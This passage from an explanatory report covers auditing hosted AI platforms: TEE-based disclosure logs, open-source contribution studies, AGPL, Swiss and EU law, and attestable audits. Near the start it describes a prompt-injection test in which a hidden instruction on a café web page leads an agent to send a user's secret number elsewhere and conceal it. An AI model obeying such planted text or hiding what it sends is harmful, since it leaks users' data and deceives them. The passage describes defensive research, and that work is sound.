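3. A separate log service, in its own TEE, saves the declaration permanently and confirms that it has done so.
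4. The AI service then sends exactly the declared contents to the declared recipient. Without the confirmation, it sends nothing.
5. The user can later ask for all their declarations. The log service numbers them and signs the latest number, so the user can tell if any are missing.

If the signed number is 6 and the operator provides only 5 records, the user knows that one is missing. The check in step 1 stops an operator from keeping two logs and showing the user the cleaner one.

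Shiina and colleagues demonstrated CORDE with an attack. A user gave an agent a secret reference number, asked it not to share the number, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not mention it. The agent complied and told the user only the opening hours. But the log showed the outgoing request, including the number. The user could report the leak without revealing the number to the operator, and a second agent inside the TEE traced the leak to the web page.

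The cost in speed was small. On 723 tasks from AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated shopping and music services, the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Each task involved about 18.5 outside requests, and each declaration took about 43 milliseconds:

18.54 × 0.0432 seconds ≈ 0.8 seconds

All 13,402 requests that reached the simulated services matched a record in the log. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, but it did equally well with and without CORDE.

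CORDE records leaks but doesn't prevent them. The café secret had already leaked by the time the user could read about it, and a user who never checks the log won't find out. An operator could also declare data in a coded form that only it can read. Shiina and colleagues assume that operators will avoid tricks that leave evidence, because they would lose their customers' trust if caught. As with chip makers, this assumption is less safe when a government can give the operator secret orders.

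Open code is useful here because attestation shows only which programs the AI and log services run. Someone still has to check that those programs declare each disclosure of user data before making it. Shiina and colleagues provide a library that marks user data and a checker that rejects code that could send it out undeclared. The checker took under eight minutes to go through the agent's code and the libraries the agent uses. It doesn't examine the inference engine, vLLM, so users or auditors must still check that vLLM sends nothing out on its own. They must also trust the hardware maker.

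CORDE would not have caught Grok Build's uploads, because it covers data leaving the protected server and those uploads left from the user's own computer. Checking the client still requires capturing its traffic.

### Whether open code makes people trust a service

No one seems to have published an experiment or survey on whether open code makes people more willing to trust or use a hosted AI service, and the reactions to Grok Build are only anecdotes. In the discussion that skp1995 started, one person called the release a tactical move by a company that had been caught, while several others praised the model's speed and price. One self-described "anti-Musk zealot" had subscribed. Gergely expects xAI to need years without another incident to regain developers' trust.

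COVID contact-tracing apps are the closest large-scale comparison. Governments asked people to install software that recorded whom they had been near, and several published the code to reassure them. Germany developed its Corona-Warn-App in public, and people downloaded it about 6.5 million times within roughly a day of its launch in June 2020. France also published code for its app, StopCovid, which launched two weeks earlier and had about 1.9 million downloads after three weeks, equivalent to under 3% of the population.

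Both governments published their app's code, so publication can't explain that gap. A more important difference is that Germany's app compared contacts on the phone, while France's sent them to a central server. People's trust in the two governments probably differed too. Download counts can't show how much each difference contributed, and they measure use more than trust.

The German and French figures are at least consistent with people preferring the app that protected them better. StopCovid was supposed to report only contacts who had been within a metre for at least 15 minutes. In June 2020 the cryptographer Gaëtan Leurent tested it and found that when a user reported an infection, it sent the server every recorded contact, however brief. The French data protection authority confirmed the fault in July. As with Grok Build, testing what the app sent revealed the problem. Most French people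 had decided against the app before they could have heard about the fault, so it doesn't explain the low uptake.

Singapore's government published code for its TraceTogether system in April 2020 and said it would use the data only for contact tracing. By January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had joined, helped by a plan to require it for entry to many public places. That month, ministers told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Nobody could have learned this from the app's code, because the police's power to obtain the data came from Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code.

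## Whether outside contributors speed up shared AI infrastructure

Supporters of open source also argue that projects develop faster when outsiders can fix bugs, add features and make the software run on new hardware. In AI, this argument mostly concerns shared infrastructure, the software that many companies' services depend on. Examples are PyTorch, a framework for training and running neural networks, and inference engines such as vLLM.

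### What "faster" could mean

People who say that a project develops faster may have any of several measures in mind, and all of them can mislead:

| Measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Changes merged per month | A spelling fix counts as much as support for a new chip, and a developer can split one change into five |
| Time from submission to merging | Rejected changes drop out of the figure, and quick approval may mean careless review |
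| Features or hardware supported | A feature can work badly, or hardly anyone may need it |
| Performance, such as answers per second | New chips raise it even if the code stays the same |

Users mostly care about the last two, but researchers mostly count changes and contributors because GitHub, which hosts most of these projects, records them automatically.

To show that openness caused a speed-up, a researcher also needs a comparison. Ideally, the researcher would watch the same project develop twice, once with public code and once without. A realistic substitute would be to take a group of companies that opened their code at different times and check whether each project sped up after its own opening while the others stayed closed. But closed projects rarely publish their histories, so researchers usually compare open projects with each other or with their own past. A before-and-after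 count is weak evidence because AI software has attracted far more work since 2022, and a project that tripled its output after opening might have tripled it anyway.

### Who writes the code

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) counts contributions up to September 2022 to three large projects: PyTorch, which Meta then ran; TensorFlow, Google's rival framework; and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and adapting models. In each project, the company in charge made about 80% of the commits in a year, and other companies made 10% to 20%. *From OSS to Open Source AI* (Ye and Zhou, 2026) cites an earlier study of company-owned open source projects in which outsiders made 56.7% of the commits. The large AI projects may therefore depend less on outsiders than company-owned projects often do.

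The measured share of outside contributions depends on whether one counts commits or lines of code. Google made 85% of TensorFlow's commits but wrote only 34% of the lines, with Nvidia, Intel and IBM among the main outside contributors. The largest contributor to PyTorch after Meta was Quansight, an outside consultancy that Meta paid to work on it. Meta could have hired Quansight to work on closed code too, so Quansight's commits are poor evidence for the benefits of openness.

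Chip makers help adapt PyTorch to their own hardware. Meta's engineers would struggle to do this alone, because a chip maker knows its hardware best and may not have released it yet. Osborne and colleagues interviewed ten developers from outside companies, one of whom described the team's first aim as to "make sure that PyTorch works well on our GPUs". Much of the planning takes place in private meetings between Meta and selected companies, for the same reason that Meta needs their help. The same developer had found it hard to help with other chip makers' proposals, which relied on details that "you will just not know as an outsider". Only these ten of the 350 people asked agreed to an interview, so the interviews can show why some companies contribute but not how common each reason is.

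### PyTorch moves from Meta to a foundation

In September 2022 Meta handed PyTorch to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open source projects. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the board. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) presented the move as a way to speed up AI research.

*Igniting Innovation* (Yue and Nagle, draft of April 2025) examines whether Meta's transfer of PyTorch to the Linux Foundation affected contributions to the project. It covers 4,138 people who contributed to PyTorch between April 2020 and September 2023, and records whether each person made at least one commit in each month. Most outsiders learned of the transfer when Meta announced it in September 2022, but a few companies had joined private talks from about April, so the study treats April to September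 2022 as a transition period.

Yue and Nagle use a method called difference-in-differences. Any increase in activity among chip makers' staff after the move could have come from a general rise in interest in AI. They therefore subtract the change among contributors who had no known employer or were at a university, whom the move should have affected less. The remainder is an estimate of the move's effect, as long as the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

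The averages in their regression tables give these rates:

| Contributors | Number | Active in an average month before April 2022 | During the transition | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1,402 | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 265 | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other outside companies | 304 | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Universities and people with no known employer | 2,167 | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

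For chip makers, the calculation with unrounded figures is:

(20.16 − 9.94) − (4.41 − 3.58) = 10.22 − 0.83 = 9.39 percentage points

Yue and Nagle's results imply that outside companies as a whole became about 35% more likely to contribute. They report 25.7% because they divide the increase by the later level instead of the earlier one, which is the usual base. Their coefficients also imply that chip makers' participation roughly doubled, so their figure of 47.1% is too low.

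The estimated change for all outside companies after the move isn't statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The estimate for chip makers is significant, and the entire gain came from them. Other outside companies, such as application developers and cloud providers, became slightly less active. The gain was modest in headcount, from about 26 active chip-maker employees in an average month before the move to about 53 afterwards.

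Meta's participation rose during the transition and then dropped sharply, partly because experienced Meta staff stopped contributing just before the announcement. Its participation rate ended up close to the earlier average, but Meta's share of active contributors fell from about 55% to 49% because other groups had grown.

One part of Yue and Nagle's draft describes the net result as a very small increase, and another describes it as no net increase. Multiplying the rates by the size of each group gives roughly 310 active contributors a month before the transition, just under 400 during it and 355 afterwards. That is an increase of about a seventh overall, but Meta's participation had been rising before the transition, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway. Either way, the effect was much smaller than Meta's announcement had suggested.

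OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after PyTorch's move, which could have led chip makers to support AI software more generally. To test this, Yue and Nagle also looked at TensorFlow, which stayed with Google. Chip makers' participation in PyTorch rose by 11.6 percentage points relative to that of other outside companies. In TensorFlow, the relative rise was only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance. A general boom in AI therefore doesn't explain the increase in PyTorch. The comparison can't rule out causes specific to PyTorch, such as version 2.0, which aimed to make new chips easier to support. But chip makers had become more active months before that version was announced in December 2022.

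### Why chip makers may have held back

Yue and Nagle explain the pattern with what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a chip maker spends a year writing code that connects its chip to PyTorch and is useless with any other framework. If Meta alone decides PyTorch's direction, it could later drop support for the chip or change the design so that the code stops working. A chip maker that foresees this will invest less. Once Meta needs other companies' votes for such decisions, the investment is safer.

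Application developers run less risk. Their products use PyTorch's general commands, which rarely change much, and the developers can keep using the open code whatever Meta decides. This would explain why they didn't respond to the move.

Some details support this explanation. Nvidia was the only chip maker in the data that didn't contribute more, and Yue and Nagle suggest that its chips were too popular for Meta to abandon. A seat on the board doesn't seem to have made the difference, since Microsoft and Amazon had seats from the start and didn't increase their contributions. Yue and Nagle also checked whether chip makers had taken over work that Meta's engineers dropped, and found that outside companies tended to do less in the parts of the code where Meta did less.

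Before the move, only Meta's employees could give a change final approval, because the public repository was a copy of Meta's internal one. According to Yue and Nagle, this was still the case in July 2024. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) likewise describes a foundation that keeps business decisions separate from technical ones. Meta could therefore still block a particular change even as the chip makers increased their work. The chip makers may have cared mainly about the votes on long-term strategy, or taken the move as a sign that Meta would treat them fairly.

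Nagle's research group receives money from the Linux Foundation and GitHub, which both benefit when companies believe in shared projects. According to the draft, neither funder had any role in the study, and the main finding of a small net effect is hardly favorable to the foundation.

PyTorch's code was open throughout the period, so the study measures what happened when Meta shared control. It can't show how quickly a closed PyTorch would have developed. But it suggests that publishing code may not be enough to attract the companies with the most specialised knowledge if they fear that the owner will later work against them. A rule that only requires an operator to publish its code wouldn't remove that fear or oblige the operator to accept help. xAI publishes the code of Grok Build but doesn't accept outside changes, so outsiders can speed up only their own copies.

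### Growth at vLLM and SGLang

Two inference engines have grown far more dramatically than PyTorch did. Li, Ye and Olowoniyi (2026), in *Engineering Signals of Human–AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era*, collected all 33,228 pull requests that vLLM and its rival SGLang merged up to June 2026. The table compares monthly averages from the first months studied (February to September 2023 for vLLM, January to May 2024 for SGLang) with those from January 2025 onwards:

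| | vLLM, first months | vLLM, since 2025 | SGLang, first months | SGLang, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per month | 38 | 797 | 42 | 743 |
| Authors per month | 12 | 274 | 14 | 186 |
| Lines added by a typical pull request | 18 | 19 | 26 | 22 |
| Comments per pull request | 0.87 | 3.63 | 0.74 | 2.81 |

Most of the growth came from having more contributors. The average vLLM author had about three pull requests merged per month in both periods, and the average SGLang author rose from three to four. Since 2025, about 40% of each month's authors in both projects have been new.

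By another measure, both projects slowed down. A typical vLLM pull request took 1.04 days to merge after the start of 2025, compared with 0.85 days over the project's whole history, and the slowest tenth took nearly 17 days or more. During the latest period, the number of pull requests merged in a month for every 100 opened fell from 69 to 54 in vLLM and from 70 to 62 in SGLang. Rejections or the backlog were therefore growing, although this ratio isn't an acceptance rate, because some pull requests merge in a later month.

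Li and colleagues state that they have no comparison group. Demand for software that serves language models rose enormously over these years, and a well-funded closed engine might have grown just as fast. A new author could also be an engineer whose employer has just assigned them to the project, rather than an outsider. The PyTorch Foundation, which now also hosts vLLM, has 33 member organisations, and some of the new authors may work for them. The figures also don't show how much of the code newcomers wrote. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of popular GitHub projects in which casual contributors made up 49% of the people but wrote only 1.7% of the commits.

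The study's claim that people, not software, drove the growth is less convincing. Li and colleagues base it on bot accounts having submitted fewer than 0.2% of the merged pull requests. GitHub's bot label identifies accounts that software operates, such as Dependabot, which proposes routine updates. An engineer who asks Codex or Claude Code to write a change will often submit it from a personal account, which GitHub counts as human. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that AI may have written a substantial share of the submissions, and say that GitHub's records can't confirm it. The steady output per author in vLLM doesn't settle the question, because many newcomers with one small change each would lower the average even if regular contributors were producing much more.

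These figures don't show whether outside contributors made either engine faster, and no one seems to have published a study that does. A fairly simple study could run every version of vLLM on the same hardware with the same requests, record which changes increased the number of answers per second, and look up who employed the contributors who made them. Some gains would be hard to attribute because one change often builds on another, but the results would be much closer to what users care about than a count of pull requests.

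### What outsiders do with released weights

There is more evidence on models, but it concerns weights rather than platform code. Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers in February 2023. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared about 6,400 people who had worked on the code for language-model papers with 4,800 contributors to popular projects outside AI. After the release, the language-model researchers' GitHub activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and the period.

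The study measures each person against their own earlier average. Someone who went from one contribution a week to three counts the same as someone who went from 10 to 30, so the increase doesn't translate directly into an amount of work. Habibi also warns against a strong causal reading. The researchers' activity was already rising before LLaMA's release, and OpenAI released GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. Programmers outside AI are also a poor control group for a boom in AI. The selection of researchers may be a problem too. The list of papers ran until about the end of 2023, so some people may have qualified as language-model researchers because of work they began after LLaMA came out, which would make the group look more active in that period.

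Simply comparing open and closed models wouldn't be any better, because companies choose which models to release openly. Habibi found that developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model openly for every 10 points by which it beat the best open model on a standard 100-point test.

*Is Open Source the Future of AI?* (Vake, Šinik and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing performance gains to outsiders. It examines a public leaderboard on which 1,829 authors had entered models, mostly modified versions of ones that companies had released. Average scores rose over time for most types of model, and some small models scored close to much larger ones. But a modified model inherits the strengths of the original, so part of the improvement came from companies releasing better originals. Authors can also adjust a model to do well on a public test without making it more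 useful. About 200 authors produced half the models, and most models had a single author.

Outsiders often discuss models but rarely send their improvements back to the original. Ye and Zhou compared 1.4 million code repositories on GitHub with a similar number of model repositories on Hugging Face. The median code repository had 24 commits, while the median model repository had two. For models published by organisations, 98.9% of committers belonged to the publisher or to Hugging Face, but only 9% of discussion participants belonged to the publisher.

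The difference has technical causes. Programmers can merge fixes to separate functions, but there is no equally simple way to combine the weights of two separately retrained models. Retraining also requires expensive hardware. Developers usually train a model privately and upload the finished file, so a low number of commits partly reflects how they use the site.

Outsiders can still help with other parts of a model project. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects. The developers described collaboration on data, software, tests and computing power as well as on the models themselves. Small, selected groups usually did the early work, and wider participation came after release. Exceptions include BigScience, in which more than 1,000 people helped develop the BLOOM model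 from the beginning.

An operator that releases weights should expect other people to build variants, some of which may be better than the original at particular tasks. Publishing platform code and accepting outside changes is more likely than releasing weights to bring the operator direct help with its own product.

### When review costs more than it saves

A project's maintainers have to spend time on every submission, including those they reject. Suppose each merged change saves them 6 hours of work, and each submission takes 1.5 hours to review. With 100 submissions, of which they merge 40, the result is:

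(40 × 6) − (100 × 1.5) = 240 − 150 = 90 hours gained

Now suppose that submissions triple but most of the extra ones are poor, so that the maintainers merge only 45 out of 300:

(45 × 6) − (300 × 1.5) = 270 − 450 = −180 hours

The maintainers now lose 180 hours, even though the number of merged changes rises by 12.5%. On these assumptions, they break even when they merge a quarter of submissions, since 1.5 ÷ 6 = 25%. The hours are invented, and real projects vary widely. The calculation also leaves out the later work of maintaining merged code and the far greater harm that a malicious contributor, like the one behind the xz backdoor, can do.

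Quick sorting can change the result. If maintainers could reject 200 of the 300 submissions after six minutes each and still find all 45 good ones among the rest, they would spend 20 hours on sorting and 150 on review:

(45 × 6) − 20 − 150 = 100 hours gained

Maintainers could use an AI model to sort contributions. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a framework for projects' AI policies, accepts this as long as a person remains accountable for the decisions. But maintainers who sort quickly will also discard some good changes, probably more often from strangers, whose work they have less reason to trust.

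AI also reduces the value of a merged change. If a maintainer with a coding agent could have made the same change in one hour, the change saves one hour instead of six. The 100 submissions in the first example would then save maintainers 40 hours but take up 150. On this reasoning, routine code from outsiders is becoming less useful to projects, while contributions that a maintainer's agent can't easily supply keep their value, such as access to an unusual chip, a clear report of a fault that appears only under heavy use, or a commitment to look after part of the code for years.

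### AI-written submissions

The flood in the second example has some basis in fact. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had marked as "slop", meaning low-value output from AI. It found 1,786 made up to the end of July 2026. The monthly count never exceeded 13 until September 2025, but it reached 342 in May 2026 and stayed at a similar level in June and July. Maintainers merged very few of these pull requests, and submitters disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of them.

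AI infrastructure was among the worst affected. Hugging Face's Transformers library received 454 of the marked pull requests, about a quarter of the total. But only 76 of the 10,000 repositories received any, and the total for the worst month was less than a third of the number of pull requests vLLM merged in June 2026.

The true number is probably much higher. Raskin and colleagues could find a pull request only if its title or label contained one of a few terms such as "slop" or "AI spam", so they would have missed bad submissions that maintainers simply closed. Maintainers may also have applied some of these terms wrongly. They usually gave no reason, and when they did, it was sometimes only that the submission looked like AI.

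Other studies looked at the effect on reviewers and contributors. Afroz and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, followed 294 repositories and found that the merge rate for one-time contributors was 18% lower than past trends predicted. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations and found that people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. That increase is too small to overwhelm a project, so the number of submissions is probably the bigger problem.

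Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 people who review code and found that most didn't reject a change just because AI had written it. The reviewers wanted a limited change with a clear reason, evidence of testing beyond the project's automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. The survey recorded what reviewers said they would do, and they may act differently when busy. Still, these would be sensible conditions for any project that accepts outside help, and a careful contributor who used AI could meet them all.

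### Projects that limit outside contributions

Rahman and colleagues cite a count in which 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories had an AI policy. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Some projects go further and restrict who can submit anything. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) gives several examples:

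- Apache Flink, which processes streams of data, closes submissions without review if they look AI-generated and the author doesn't seem to have refined them.
- Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation sites, tells contributors to get approval first, after receiving unrequested AI-written changes of about 1,000 lines.
- Kilo Code, a coding agent, limits each contributor to three pull requests at a time.
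- PocketBase, a ready-made server for small applications, has temporarily stopped accepting pull requests from anyone who isn't already a collaborator, and blames "recent LLM spam".

These limits protect reviewers' time, but *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) warns that they may also deter legitimate contributors, and notes that researchers have not yet measured this effect. Losing them could seriously hurt a project like vLLM, where about 40% of each month's authors are new. Requiring approval before anyone writes code seems less harmful than a ban, because a chip maker with a serious proposal can easily ask first.

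An operator that publishes its code mainly so people can check it can impose any of these limits without weakening the checks. Even if the project accepts no pull requests, outsiders can still read the code, rebuild the program and compare hashes. The operator still needs to let them report faults, and reports have the same volume problem, since people can also generate them with AI.

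## Writing open code into contracts and law

X and xAI released their code voluntarily, so they could decide what to leave out and when to stop updating it. A customer can require publication by contract, and a legislature can require it by law. Either has to specify what the operator must publish, because an operator could meet a general demand for an "open-source platform" by publishing only its phone app.

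### Six forms of the requirement

The table runs roughly from the weakest condition to the strongest:

| Requirement | What a buyer or regulator can check | What it costs the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Published client | What the user's device can send, and which remote settings can change that | Little, since users already have the program |
| Published server code | Whether the code has faults, and whether its logic matches the operator's promises | Staff time to remove passwords and other companies' code and to answer reports; competitors and attackers can read it too |
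| Releases tied to production versions | Which code the operator says was live on a given date | An automatic release process, with a rule for delaying security fixes |
| Reproducible builds | Whether a program came from the published source | Engineering work to remove every source of variation and keep new ones out |
| Attestation | Whether the server runs that program | Suitable hardware, some speed, and the freedom to log in to a live server and repair it |
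| The right and practical means to run the platform | How the whole system behaves in the buyer's own tests, and whether the buyer can leave | Exclusive control of the code and perhaps the weights, plus the work of documenting them |

A buyer doesn't have to work up through every row of the table. Apple's customers get attestation even though they can see only part of the source code, and a buyer who can run the entire platform still has no evidence of what the operator's own servers do. A law firm worried about confidentiality should put attestation first. A hospital that would have to cancel appointments if its supplier went bankrupt needs the means to run the platform itself, including a licence for the weights or a substitute model it has already tested.

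A contract that ties releases to dates commits the operator to a specific statement, such as that commit 4e19 handled every request on 3 March. This takes little effort for the protection it provides. It doesn't prove what ran, but if a log or a former employee later shows that the statement was false, the customer can point to a breach.

### The Affero GPL

Under the ordinary GNU General Public License, a company that gives people a modified program must also give them its source. A company that only runs the modified program on a server doesn't distribute copies, so it doesn't have to share the source. Section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0* (2007), or AGPL, requires such a company to offer the source of its modified version to people who use it over a network.

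As *Reading AGPL* (Mitchell, 2021) summarizes the section, if an operator modifies the program and people can interact with the modified version over a network, the operator must prominently offer all of them the source of that version. The source must be available free of charge from a network server. It includes the scripts needed to build, install and run the program, but not general-purpose tools or standard system libraries.

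Suppose an operator takes an AGPL chat server and adds one line that copies every message into a database. It must offer its users the version with that line. Several things fall outside the duty, however:

- **Unmodified programs.** An operator that runs an exact copy owes its users no offer. A contributor to a Debian mailing list, in *Re: AGPLv3 Compliance and Debian Users* (2013), recalled that the licence's drafters had specifically rejected a broader trigger. The source is usually public somewhere in this case, but users may not know which program or version to look for.
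- **The owner's own code.** The licence doesn't bind the developer who grants it, according to a Free Software Foundation FAQ that Joe C. (2005) quotes. A company that owns all its platform's code can publish one version under the AGPL and run another.
- **Other software on the server.** The operator could put the copying line in a separate program that sits in front of the chat server. The GNU Project, in *Why the Affero GPL*, concedes that having the source doesn't tell users what else may be examining or changing their data.
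- **Weights and settings.** The licence covers the program and the code needed to run it. A model that the operator loads from a separate file probably falls outside it.

Programmers have also debated whether an operator could leave the source-code offer in the modified program but use a separate proxy to remove the link before users see it. A judge might well treat that as a trick, but section 13 regulates the modified program, not the whole service.

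Enforcement is also weak for customers. It is normally up to the copyright holder to complain, and a first-time offender that complies within 30 days of the holder's notice keeps its licence. An operator could also offer a clean version of the source and run a different one, and the licence gives users no way to detect this. A buyer who needs the source should therefore secure a right to it in the contract, even if the platform uses the AGPL.

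### Switzerland's two rules

Since 1 January 2024, Switzerland has had a general public-code law for its federal authorities, known as EMBAG in German and EMOTA in English. According to the federal cybersecurity centre (NCSC), Article 9 requires these authorities to publish the source code of software they develop or commission for their tasks, unless third parties' rights or security reasons rule it out.

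The Swiss Federal Chancellery, in *Em002-7 Strategic Aspects of Procurement and Open Source Software* (2025), advises that no law requires a preference for open source in procurement. An office may demand open source if it can show that this meets its specific needs better. Tom's Hardware read more into the law, reporting in *Switzerland mandates government agencies use open-source software* that agencies must use open source throughout the public sector.

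Governments mostly buy hosted AI ready-made, and the Chancellery's guidance generally exempts existing software from the duty to publish. The exemption doesn't cover parts that a vendor develops or adapts for the government, and the same rule applies to online services. A federal office that subscribes to a standard chatbot therefore gets no right to the chatbot's code. If the office pays the vendor to connect the chatbot to its case files, the new connection must in principle be public. The Chancellery recommends asking for permission to publish in the original tender, because offices usually need adaptations eventually.

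Each authority is responsible for its own compliance. The Swiss Federal Chancellery, in *Em002 Strategic Guidelines for Open Source Software in the Federal Administration* (2025), notes that there is no common platform for publishing code and no extra money or staff for supporting it. The law requires authorities to publish source code, but not to prove that their servers run it. Authorities have published code, and the Swiss Federal Administration keeps a catalogue that includes example programs for developers, components for producing datasets and the software behind the catalogue itself. A long catalogue is evidence of compliance, but it gives little indication of whether citizens can check the systems that make decisions about them.

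Internet voting has a much stricter rule. It isn't AI, but it shares the basic problem that people depend on a server they can't see. After Swiss Post withdrew its flawed system in 2019, the government rewrote the requirements. Article 11 of the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery Ordinance of 25 May 2022 on Electronic Voting (VEleS)* (2022) requires cantons to ensure publication of:

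- the source code, including files with the relevant parameters
- evidence that the programs were generated from that source
- the instructions experts need to compile, run and analyse the system on their own machines.

The German text on droit-bilingue.ch, a site that reprints Swiss law, adds a duty to describe known faults. It exempts widely used, regularly updated third-party components, such as operating systems and databases, as well as the source code of connected government portals.

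The rules on access also lift the restrictions of 2019. The Swiss Federal Chancellery now requires free access to the code, without registration, well before the system is used. Anyone may modify and run the code for non-commercial purposes and publish any flaws they find. According to droit-bilingue.ch, the owner can take legal action over its terms of use only against people who use the code commercially or in live operation.

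Publishing source code doesn't replace other tests. Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024) reports that a hacker who attacked the system that July earned 1,500 francs for a confirmed finding, plus a 3,000-franc bonus for being first. Swiss Post then improved the voting server. Official examiners also look at the operator. In one examination from the Swiss Federal Chancellery, they noted that the public code repository was in the United States, although a rule required all data to stay in Switzerland.

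This ordinance is a better model for a hosted AI platform than Article 9. It calls for parameters, proof of the build and a system that outsiders can run, all of which X's 2025 release lacked. An equivalent for AI would also need to cover the weights and system prompts.

### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act lets regulators and researchers examine large platforms, but it doesn't require the platforms to publish code. Bekavac and Mayer summarise the relevant articles. Under Article 27, platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language. Under Article 40(3), regulators can demand that platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU explain the design and logic of those systems. Article 40(4) gives vetted researchers access to non-public data they need to assess systemic risks.

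Article 40(4) doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that it doesn't exclude it either. A researcher can therefore ask for code but can't count on getting it. The platform can also ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. These articles apply to online platforms and search engines, so they don't cover a chatbot that a company provides only to its own staff.

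The AI Act, adopted in 2024, encourages openness more through exemptions than through requirements. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, use a prohibited practice or have specific transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Developers who openly license a general-purpose model and publish its weights, architecture and usage information can skip some technical documentation, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Ansari notes that the Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

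These exemptions apply to a system or model and not the service around it, so a company could publish its weights, qualify for the lighter documentation and keep its server code secret. The Act lets market surveillance authorities see the source code of a high-risk system, but only if they give reasons, need the code to assess compliance, and have already found tests and documents insufficient. They must keep the code confidential.

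The Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers products such as apps and devices, along with any remote processing they need for which the manufacturer is responsible. It may therefore not cover a chatbot that people can reach only through a website. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, and foundations that support open projects for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. Makers of some important categories of open-source product can assess their own compliance if they publish the technical documentation. Manufacturers must list the components in their software but don't have to publish the list.

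None of the three laws gives ordinary users a right to read a hosted AI platform's code or to find out which program its servers run.

### The case against a general requirement

A law could require hosted AI platforms to publish the code that logs, stores and forwards users' data, and require confidential inspection of the rest. If a law required them to publish all their code, operators would first object that it contains trade secrets, such as methods for serving more customers on the same hardware. That objection is fair, but it is much weaker for the code that handles users' data, which seldom gives a company its advantage.

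Gaming is a more serious problem for filters. If a spam filter blocks messages that score above 0.80 and its code is public, a spammer can privately reword a message until it scores 0.79. Bekavac and Mayer left advice on gaming X's feed out of their audit because of this danger. An operator can publish the filter's logic and show the exact thresholds only to inspectors, but that won't help when the filter is a model that a spammer could download and test against.

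A universal duty to publish code would also expose the code of operators that lack the staff to fix the flaws attackers find. A law could allow short delays for security fixes and apply to larger operators first, but some small operators would still be less safe than before unless somebody paid for reviews of their code.

The last objection is that publishing code can make a platform look open when it isn't. Bekavac and Mayer cite the researchers Meßmer and Degeling, who warn that rules without concrete audit methods encourage "audit-washing". In 2023, Musk said that X's code release would let anyone determine "with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Under a law that required only source code, X could have complied without publishing its ranking models and still made the same claim.

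That problem is hard to solve with a general law because the evidence needed depends on the service. A duty that covers only public systems affecting people's rights, and specifies the evidence required as the Swiss voting rules do, seems easier to justify than a duty on every chatbot.

### Certifying software that stays secret

Public code may not be necessary if somebody trustworthy can check secret code. An ordinary attestation gives only the hash of a secret program, so the customer has to trust the developer about what the program does. In *Attestable Audit*, published in October 2026, Takuma Imamura of the Japanese company Acompany proposes having software inside a TEE check the code.

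Suppose that the source 4e19 and the program a7c2 from the earlier example are now both secret. The proposal works like this:

1. The developer puts the source into an attestable build service. It returns a certificate that source 4e19 produced program a7c2.
2. The developer puts the same source into an attestable auditor, which runs an agreed set of tests. It returns a certificate that source 4e19 got certain results.
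3. The developer installs a7c2 on its server and sends the customer both certificates.
4. The customer's software gets a fresh attestation from the server, which shows that it is running a7c2.
5. The customer's software confirms that genuine copies of the build service and the auditor issued the certificates, and that both certificates name the same source and build settings.

The customer now knows that the running program was built from source code that got those results, without having seen the program or its source. The tests could include automated searches for crashes, a review by an AI model, or checking a mathematical proof. The same method works for weights, since the auditor could run a secret model through a benchmark and certify its score.

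Some code must still be public, because if the auditor were secret too, customers would have to trust whoever made it. Imamura requires the build service and the auditor to be open to inspection, either as source with a reproducible build or as downloadable programs. These two components contain far less code than a whole platform, and many operators could share them.

The certificate is only as informative as the test. A developer can also run many audits and present the favourable ones, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tests themselves. For tests with an element of chance, that isn't quite enough. If an unsuitable model has a 5% chance of passing, 20 independent attempts give it this chance of passing at least once:

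1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The customer should therefore also require the auditor to enter every attempt in a public log, including the failures.

Imamura's prototype covers a small part of the design. It runs a syntax check and a security scanner on a Python script inside an Intel TEE and produces a signed result. Nobody has yet shown the complete chain working for a large AI platform. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from current TEEs with equipment costing less than $1,000. A dishonest developer who hosted the auditor could forge its certificates, so Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result.

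### Escrow and inspection by experts

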